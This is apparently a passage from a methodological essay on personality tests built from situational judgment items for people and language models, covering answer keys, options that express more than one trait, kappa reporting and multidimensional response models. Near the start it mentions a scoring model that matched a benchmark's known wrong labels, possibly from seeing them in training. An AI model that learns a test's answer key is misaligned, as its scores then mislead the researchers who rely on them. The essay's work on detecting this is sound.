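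Finally, the test maker should publish the scores under both keys and list each changed option with the reason for the change. In the flattery example, readers would see that model A scores 50 under the old key and 60 under the new one, while model B scores 65 and 55. They would know that the ranking depends on ten labels, and could read those ten items to decide which labels they agree with.

Keeping the old key also lets researchers check whether a model has learned it. Land and Bikel found that one model trained to score other models' responses agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, while similar models agreed with 38%. It may have seen the benchmark's labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such tests. Researchers should suspect the same causes if a model matches a trait test's known errors far more often than similar models do.

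## Options that express more than one trait

The invented judges who rated the laughing colleagues item split evenly over option D, in which the speaker stops and asks the two whisperers whether anything was unclear, perhaps because the option expresses two traits. Asking takes composure, which suggests low self-consciousness, but it also takes assertiveness. A composed but unassertive speaker would probably carry on instead, and a self-conscious but assertive one might ask because the laughter hurt. An option is cross-loading if choosing it depends on more than one trait, and a key that scores it for only one trait leaves out the others.

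Cross-loading is common in SJTs. Grand (2020) notes in *A General Response Process Theory for Situational Judgment Tests* that researchers usually treat an answer as a sign of several underlying qualities. Cross-loading does little harm in a test of overall job performance, but it can ruin a score that is meant to measure one trait.

### What a second trait does to the score

Suppose each item on an honesty scale has one honest and one dishonest option, and the honest one is also the kinder of the two. Let $\theta_1$ be a respondent's honesty and $\theta_2$ their agreeableness, both in standard deviations from the average, and let $P$ be the probability of choosing the honest option:

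$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = 1.0\,\theta_1 + 0.8\,\theta_2$

If two respondents are average in honesty, but one is average in agreeableness and the other is one standard deviation above average, the first chooses the honest option 50% of the time and the second 69%. On a 22-item scale they score about 11 and 15, although they are equally honest. A third respondent, who is average in agreeableness but half a standard deviation more honest than the other two, chooses the honest option 62% of the time and scores about 14, one point below the more agreeable respondent.

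Adding items does not help if the second trait affects them all in the same direction. If the two traits were unrelated, the score on a very long test of this kind would correlate about .78 with honesty and .62 with agreeableness. Coefficient alpha would not reveal the problem, because both traits make the items correlate with each other. But if agreeableness raised scores on half the items and lowered them on the other half, its effects would largely cancel out in the total.

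The mixture is harder to notice when the traits are correlated. If honesty and agreeableness correlated .50 in people, the same long test would correlate about .90 with honesty, and a validation study would look reassuring. In any group where the two traits were unrelated, the test's correlation with honesty would fall to .78. Nobody knows how closely the traits are related in language models, so a key that works well for people may work less well for models.

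### Mixed options, correlated traits and flattering answers

An option can correlate with a second trait without cross-loading on it. The two traits may themselves be correlated across people, in which case the option needs no repair. Respondents may also choose the option because it makes them look good, in which case it will correlate with every trait that people like to say they have.

To find out whether correlated traits are the explanation, the test maker needs a separate measure of each trait. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the option's correlations with the target trait and the second trait, and $r_{12}$ the correlation between the traits. The part of the second trait's relationship that the target does not explain is:

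$\beta_2 = \frac{r_2 - r_1 r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$

Suppose an option correlates .30 with the target trait, and the target correlates .50 with a second trait. A pure option would then correlate .15 with the second trait, and $\beta_2$ would be zero. If the option instead correlated .30 with the second trait, $\beta_2$ would be .20. With 200 respondents the standard error is about .08, so this value would be hard to dismiss as chance.

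Li and colleagues published enough figures to apply this reasoning to a whole scale. Their GPT-4-written compliance items correlated .36 with a questionnaire scale for compliance, but .39 with the scales for gregariousness and openness to ideas. The questionnaire scales for compliance and gregariousness also correlated .36 with each other. If the scenario items measured only compliance, they should have correlated about .13 with gregariousness (.36 × .36), or about .22 after allowing for the low reliability of the compliance questionnaire. The observed .39 is well above both, so the correlation between the two traits cannot fully explain it.

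The compliance items do not seem to reflect any one other trait in particular either. They correlated between .33 and .39 with all five questionnaire scales, counting low self-consciousness as the favourable end. A scale that is about equally related to being sociable, curious, disciplined, calm and accommodating may partly measure the wish to give a good answer. *The Internal Structure of Situational Judgment Tests Reflects Candidate Main Effects: Not Dimensions or Situations* makes a related argument about SJTs in general, that candidates differ mainly in their overall scores and not in the separate qualities that test makers name.

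Li and colleagues note that their scenario scales correlated less with each other (.38 on average) than the questionnaire scales did (.50). Some of this difference arises because the scenario scales were less reliable, and measurement error lowers correlations. Correcting each correlation for the reliability of its two scales raises the averages to about .56 and .63, so the scenario scales were still slightly more distinct.

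The test maker can test desirability more directly by comparing honest answers with those of people told to make a good impression, as in the earlier study of 162 students. Some options may be much more popular in the second group. If nearly all of them are keyed high, rewording a single option won't change the pattern, and the test needs some attractive options keyed low and some unattractive options keyed high.

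### Recognizing the level but not the trait

TRAIT's human raters judged only whether an option was high or low, not which trait it expressed. An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how much accuracy on these two tasks can differ. They trained a classifier, T-Evaluator, on TRAIT's labels. Given an option with its situation and question, it predicts either the level or which of eight traits the option expresses. They tested it on the IPIP-NEO, a Big Five questionnaire for people with versions of 120 and 300 statements, such as "You have a vivid imagination." The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

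| Classifier | Level (120 statements) | Trait (120) | Level (300) | Trait (300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 100 | 49 | 99 | 42 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 100 | 55 | 98 | 50 |
| GPT-4, ten examples | 98 | 60 | 98 | 56 |
| T-Evaluator | 94 | 65 | 93 | 64 |

Without examples, GPT-4 correctly identified the level, high or low, of all 120 statements but assigned 54 of them to the wrong trait. A rater can evidently tell high from low almost perfectly while often misidentifying the trait.

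This does not mean that 45% of the statements mix traits, because GPT-4 may not know exactly where psychologists draw the boundaries. Giving it ten examples raised its score to 60%. Some boundaries are also conventions. Feeling at ease among strangers could count as extraversion or as low self-consciousness, and a questionnaire has to assign it to one of them. Having psychologists sort the same statements would show how much of the error is due to GPT-4.

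The 55% figure is even less informative about scenario options. A statement describes a general habit, whereas an option describes one act and often leaves out the motive, which should make its trait harder to name. But the situation also narrows the range of likely traits. In a story about a broken promise, for example, honesty is more likely to matter than imagination. Finding the error rate for TRAIT's options would require testing those options directly.

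Lee and colleagues take T-Evaluator's result as a sign of TRAIT's quality, because T-Evaluator averaged 79.6% over both tasks on the shorter version, compared with 79.2% for GPT-4 with ten examples. That is a difference of one judgment in 240. T-Evaluator was better than GPT-4 at naming traits and worse at naming levels, so TRAIT's labels contain usable information about traits, but T-Evaluator could have learned some of it from the topics of the situations instead of the behaviour in the options. Judges could run a more direct test with little work by sorting a hundred TRAIT options among the eight traits, with "several" and "none" as further choices.

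### "Trait bleed" in a test with six traits

Cross-loading is a more serious problem in the police test by Yost and colleagues, where each of the six options stands for a different HEXACO trait. An option that fits two traits has no correct label under such a key. The researchers call this problem "trait bleed". They used GPT-4.1 to turn 20 expert-written scenarios into 4,000, and after the first round their psychologists found options that could belong to several traits.

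They responded with a second prompt. In it, they told the model which trait each option should express and asked it to rate the fit from 1 (poor) to 5 (very strong), explain any overlap with other traits, and rewrite every option rated below 5. GPT-4.1 wrote the scenarios and also made these corrections.

A psychologist, a patrol officer and two language models then rated 30 of the finished items. The table compares the two human experts with the GPT model that served as a judge. The paper reports two sets of agreement figures, one in the main text and one in an appendix, and labels both Cohen's kappa.

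| Trait of the option | Experts' mean rating | GPT's mean rating | Agreement, main text | Agreement, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Emotionality | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Extraversion | 4.87 | 5.00 | .87 | 0 |
| Agreeableness | 4.97 | 4.50 | .53 | .07 |
| Conscientiousness | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Openness | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

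Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance, then:

$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$

The figures in the main text appear to be $p_o$ alone. GPT gave all 30 extraversion options a 5, and the experts' mean implies 26 fives and four fours, so they agreed on 26 of 30, or .87. Kappa is always 0 when only one rater gives every option the same rating, and the appendix reports 0. For agreeableness, the means imply agreement on 16 of 30 (.53) and a kappa of .07, which also match the reported values. For the four perfect scores, both raters gave every option a 5, so the kappa formula divides zero by zero and 1.00 is only a convention.

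Yost and colleagues correctly point out that kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all ratings are at the top of the scale, so the .07 doesn't prove that the raters seriously disagreed. But ratings that vary so little also can't show that the raters would have recognized an impure option. The researchers could have checked this by including some options that hadn't yet been rewritten. If those had also received fives, the ratings would be weak evidence that the rewritten options were pure.

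There are other reasons not to treat these near-ceiling ratings as evidence of purity. The raters could see in the rubric which trait each option was meant to express. GPT-4.1 had already rewritten whatever it rated below 5, so high ratings from a related model were likely. Yost and colleagues acknowledge that they used no outside annotators for the scenario items. Even a flawless result on 30 options per trait would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 10%.

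They also wrote a second rubric that hides the labels and lets the judge divide an option between traits, for example 0.7 honesty-humility and 0.3 conscientiousness. How often judges recover the intended trait under this rubric would be much better evidence than the alignment ratings.

The published examples suggest that some options would be hard to tell apart. In one item, a trainer tells a probationary officer to cut corners when recording evidence in an exercise. In both the honesty-humility and conscientiousness options, the officer follows the full recording procedure, in the first because transparency matters and in the second because thoroughness matters. In the agreeableness option, the officer quietly goes along with the trainer, which means breaking the rules. A respondent who cares mainly about following rules could choose either of the first two options and would have a strong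 reason to avoid the third, whatever their honesty or agreeableness.

Rewriting the options may have made this problem worse. The easiest way to make an option clearly express one trait is to state the motive, as in "Wanting to maintain harmony" or "Curious about innovations". Judges can then label the option easily, and so can the model taking the test. But people or models who want to follow the procedure may still choose between the first two options almost at random.

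Yost and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5-7B play 1,504 invented police officers, who answered 500 scenarios and a HEXACO questionnaire. For five traits, the share of choices that expressed the trait correlated with its questionnaire score, from .22 for emotionality to .50 for extraversion. For honesty-humility the correlation was −.12, which suggests a problem with the scores for that trait. The researchers observe that these officers often chose the honesty option even when they lacked the trait, as we would expect if the option attracted everyone who prefers to follow the rules.

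### When one trait's gain is another's loss

Even if every option expressed only one trait, a format with one option per trait would produce only relative scores. Choosing one trait's option means passing over the other five, so the six traits' shares of a respondent's choices always add up to 100%. These shares describe which traits the respondent chooses over the others, not how much of each trait the respondent has. Psychologists call such scores ipsative.

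Eleanor Hagedorn, one of the invented officers, scored 2.38 standard deviations above average for conscientiousness on the questionnaire but chose the conscientious option in only 8.3% of scenarios. Her honesty-humility score was even higher, and she scored well above average on the other four traits. Yost and colleagues explain that when several traits are high, the test brings out those that matter most to the decision. That may be true, but someone who saw only the 8.3% would conclude that she was careless.

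The constraint also creates negative correlations between traits. Suppose $k$ shares have equal variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. Their sum never changes, so its variance is zero:

$k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho = -\frac{1}{k-1}$

With six traits, the average correlation between their shares is −.20, even if the traits are unrelated. Real shares have unequal variances, and the most variable one tends to correlate strongly and negatively with the others. In the police test, the most variable share was conscientiousness, which averaged 56% with a standard deviation of 21 points across officers, compared with 15 points for agreeableness and at most 6 for each of the other four.

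Yost and colleagues report correlations of −.86 between the conscientiousness and agreeableness shares and −.85 between conscientiousness and openness. They interpret these as a sign of a rule-bound outlook that limits warmth and creativity. The officers may well have such an outlook, but the shares would show a similar pattern without it, because when over half of all choices go to one trait, any choices it loses must go to the others. The low correlations between different traits in ActTraitBench are more informative because its tasks score one trait at a time.

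Relative scores can still show that a model puts procedure before harmony when the two conflict, which may be what a police department wants to know. But they can't establish that one model is more honest than another, since a model could gain on honesty merely by becoming less agreeable. Ranking the six options does not remove the constraint, because the ranks also add up to a fixed total. Having respondents rate each option separately does remove it, but researchers then have to deal with differences in how respondents use the rating scale.

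### Rewriting the item

Rewriting a cross-loading option is the easiest remedy and usually the first to try. The situation may need as much attention as the option. Schäpers and Freudenstein describe "construct-driven" SJTs, in which the situation contains cues that prompt behaviour relevant to one trait. Such tests, including the one by Mussel and colleagues, have correlated highly with measures of the same trait and less with measures of other traits.

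In the laughing colleagues item, the whispering is a good cue for self-consciousness, but it also gives an assertive speaker two people to confront. If the laughter came from the back of a dark hall, the speaker would find it hard to confront anyone, and the options could focus on how much the speaker worries. The test maker could then replace D with a clearly calm reaction, such as forgetting about the laughter by the next slide.

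Rewriting an item to remove every trace of other traits can leave a situation in which nobody would behave in an interesting way. Some traits, such as compliance, are also hard to isolate.

### Rating every option on every trait

Judges can rate each option on several traits, instead of only the intended one, to show which options need work. They should not know which trait the item targets, and it also helps to have them rate how good the action would make someone look. The table extends the earlier invented ratings of the laughing colleagues item, using the same scale from 1 to 5.

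| Option | Self-consciousness | Assertiveness | Looks good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: checks own clothes | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| B: loses the thread | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| C: carries on | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| D: asks what was unclear | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

D is a clear sign of assertiveness and an unclear sign of self-consciousness, so its point belongs on another scale, if anywhere. The last column shows that both high options look bad and both low ones look good, so a respondent who wants to impress will score 0. The test maker could add a low option that looks worse, such as talking on without noticing that half the room has stopped listening.

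The method is more work for the judges. A 22-item scale with four options per item has 88 options, and rating them on all six HEXACO traits takes 528 judgments per judge. Judges can reasonably rate only the two or three traits most likely to interfere, plus desirability. The ratings also describe what an option appears to express, which may differ from what leads people to choose it, as it did for most of the labels tested in *Value Portrait*.

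If an option unavoidably expresses a second trait, the test maker can keep the option and balance that trait across the scale. For example, assertive behaviour can count as low self-consciousness in some items and high in others. The second trait then adds noise but does not consistently raise or lower anyone's score.

### Giving one option points on several traits

A multi-trait key accepts that an option expresses several traits and gives it points for each. If $k_{it}(c_i)$ is the number of points that option $c_i$ of item $i$ earns on trait $t$, then the score for that trait is:

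$S_t = \sum_i k_{it}(c_i)$

Options A and B might each earn 1 for self-consciousness and 0 for assertiveness, option D the reverse, and option C 0 for both. Scoring each option on both traits uses more of the information in each choice, and the scores are as easy to calculate as with an ordinary key.

The drawback is that one choice now affects two scores. Suppose, as in the earlier invented sample, that 25% of people choose A or B and 25% choose D. Anyone who earns the point for self-consciousness misses the point for assertiveness, and the two item scores correlate −.33. A test made up of such items would produce the same correlation between the totals if everyone answered at random with these probabilities. A researcher might report that self-conscious people are unassertive even though the scoring key created the relationship.

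Scoring each trait from different items removes the problem. A test maker can use half the items for self-consciousness and half for assertiveness, though this makes the test longer. If both traits must be scored from the same items, the test maker should at least compare the correlation between the scores with the correlation that random answers would produce.

A multi-trait key also does not remove the effect of assertiveness from the self-consciousness score. Assertive speakers who choose D still earn 0 for self-consciousness, whether or not they earn a point for assertiveness. To correct for that, the test maker needs a model that estimates both traits together.

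### The multidimensional nominal response model

The nominal response model described earlier gives each option one slope, for one trait. The multidimensional version gives it a slope for every trait. With $D$ traits, the probability of choosing option $k$ is:

$P_k(\boldsymbol\theta) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{d=1}^{D} a_{kd}\theta_d + c_k\right)}{\sum_h \exp\left(\sum_{d=1}^{D} a_{hd}\theta_d + c_h\right)}$

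Here $\theta_d$ is the respondent's level of trait $d$, $a_{kd}$ is the slope of option $k$ for that trait, and the intercept $c_k$ again reflects the option's popularity. Only differences between options matter, so the slopes for each trait are usually set to sum to zero, as are the intercepts.

The table uses invented slopes for the laughing colleagues item. The last two columns compare two speakers of average self-consciousness, one with average assertiveness and one a standard deviation above average.

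| Option | Self-consciousness slope | Assertiveness slope | Intercept | Average speaker | Assertive speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: checks own clothes | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 18% | 14% |
| B: loses the thread | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 12% | 8% |
| C: carries on | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 45% | 37% |
| D: asks what was unclear | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 25% | 41% |

Under the published key, the average speaker has a 30% chance of earning the point for self-consciousness and the assertive speaker only 22%, although they are equally self-conscious. The model avoids this error because it attributes the choice of D mainly to assertiveness. It then uses the other items to estimate the speaker's self-consciousness.

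The drawback is that the model needs many parameters, up to $(K-1)(D+1)$ for an item with $K$ options and $D$ traits. That is nine for an item with four options and two traits, or 198 for a scale of 22 such items. Slopes for rarely chosen options are the hardest to estimate. If 10% of respondents choose an option, the standard error of its slope is at least about 0.24 with 200 people and 0.11 with 1,000, so a modest cross-loading of 0.3 would be detectable only in the larger sample. The model also doesn't determine which of its dimensions is self-consciousness, so the researcher has to fix that, for example by including questionnaire scales or some items whose options are known to express only one trait.

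Evidence on SJTs comes mainly from the simpler one-trait version of the model. Zu and Kyllonen (2020), in *Nominal Response Model Is Useful for Scoring Multiple-Choice Situational Judgment Tests*, used it in two large studies. In the first, on managing emotions, it gave more reliable scores and higher correlations with outside measures than seven other scoring methods. In the second, on teamwork, the methods hardly differed. They suggest that the model helps most where the right key is ambiguous, which fits the earlier results of Guo and colleagues. A one-trait model can show that option D is a weak marker, but not that assertiveness is the reason.

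Yost and colleagues fitted a version with six traits to the choices of 250 invented officers in 150 scenarios. However, they fixed in advance which trait each option belonged to and gave each scenario a single slope for all six options:

$P_k(\boldsymbol\theta) = \frac{\exp\left(a\,\theta_{d(k)} + c_k\right)}{\sum_h \exp\left(a\,\theta_{d(h)} + c_h\right)}$

where $d(k)$ is the trait assigned to option $k$. This reduces the parameters per item from 35 to six, but it also rules out cross-loading by assumption. If the honesty option attracted conscientious officers, the model would have no slope with which to express it. The slope was above 1 in 76% of scenarios, which means that most scenarios distinguish between the officers. It does not mean that they distinguish them by the intended traits.

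The estimated traits are still relative. Adding the same amount to all six of an officer's traits multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the probabilities do not change. The choices therefore contain no information about an officer's overall level, and the estimate of that level comes only from the model's starting assumption that the average is zero. An officer who is high on all six traits gets much the same estimates as one who is low on all six.

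Yost and colleagues then tested whether the estimated traits predict the choice of the matching options. Five of the six did so significantly according to the appendix, but only four according to the main text. The exception in the appendix was emotionality, whose option the officers rarely chose. The test is partly circular, because the traits were estimated from the same kind of choices they were used to predict. A stricter test would estimate the traits from half the scenarios, then use every trait to predict the choice of each option in the other half. An option would be identified as cross-loading if a second trait helped to predict it.

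Their analysis of variance also calls for caution because it appears to treat the option codes, which run from 0 for agreeableness to 5 for openness, as quantities. The choice shares published elsewhere in the paper would give those codes a variance of 2.37, close to the reported total of 2.40. If so, the analysis's estimates that the scenario accounts for 39% of the variation in responses and the officer for 4% would change if the traits were listed in a different order.

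The same family of models can treat desirability as a further dimension. Seitz and colleagues (2025), in *What if applicants fake their responses?*, did this with 3,046 job applicants' answers to a personality test. They used a pilot study of how faking affects each item to set the slopes of the faking dimension in advance. Adding this dimension improved the model's fit, even after allowing for response habits such as preferring extreme answers, and made the measured traits more distinct. For a scenario test, the slopes could come from ratings of how good each option looks. *Estimation of Response Styles Using the Multidimensional Nominal Response Model* (Falk and Ju, 2020) is a tutorial on fitting this kind of model to response habits.

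A test given only to language models rarely has enough distinct respondents to estimate such slopes. A test maker can instead write two versions of the same item that differ only in the suspected second trait, such as a polite and a blunt way of admitting the same mistake, and give both to each model. If a model admits the mistake 80% of the time when the wording is polite and 50% when it is blunt, its honesty score depends heavily on how many of the honest options are polite.
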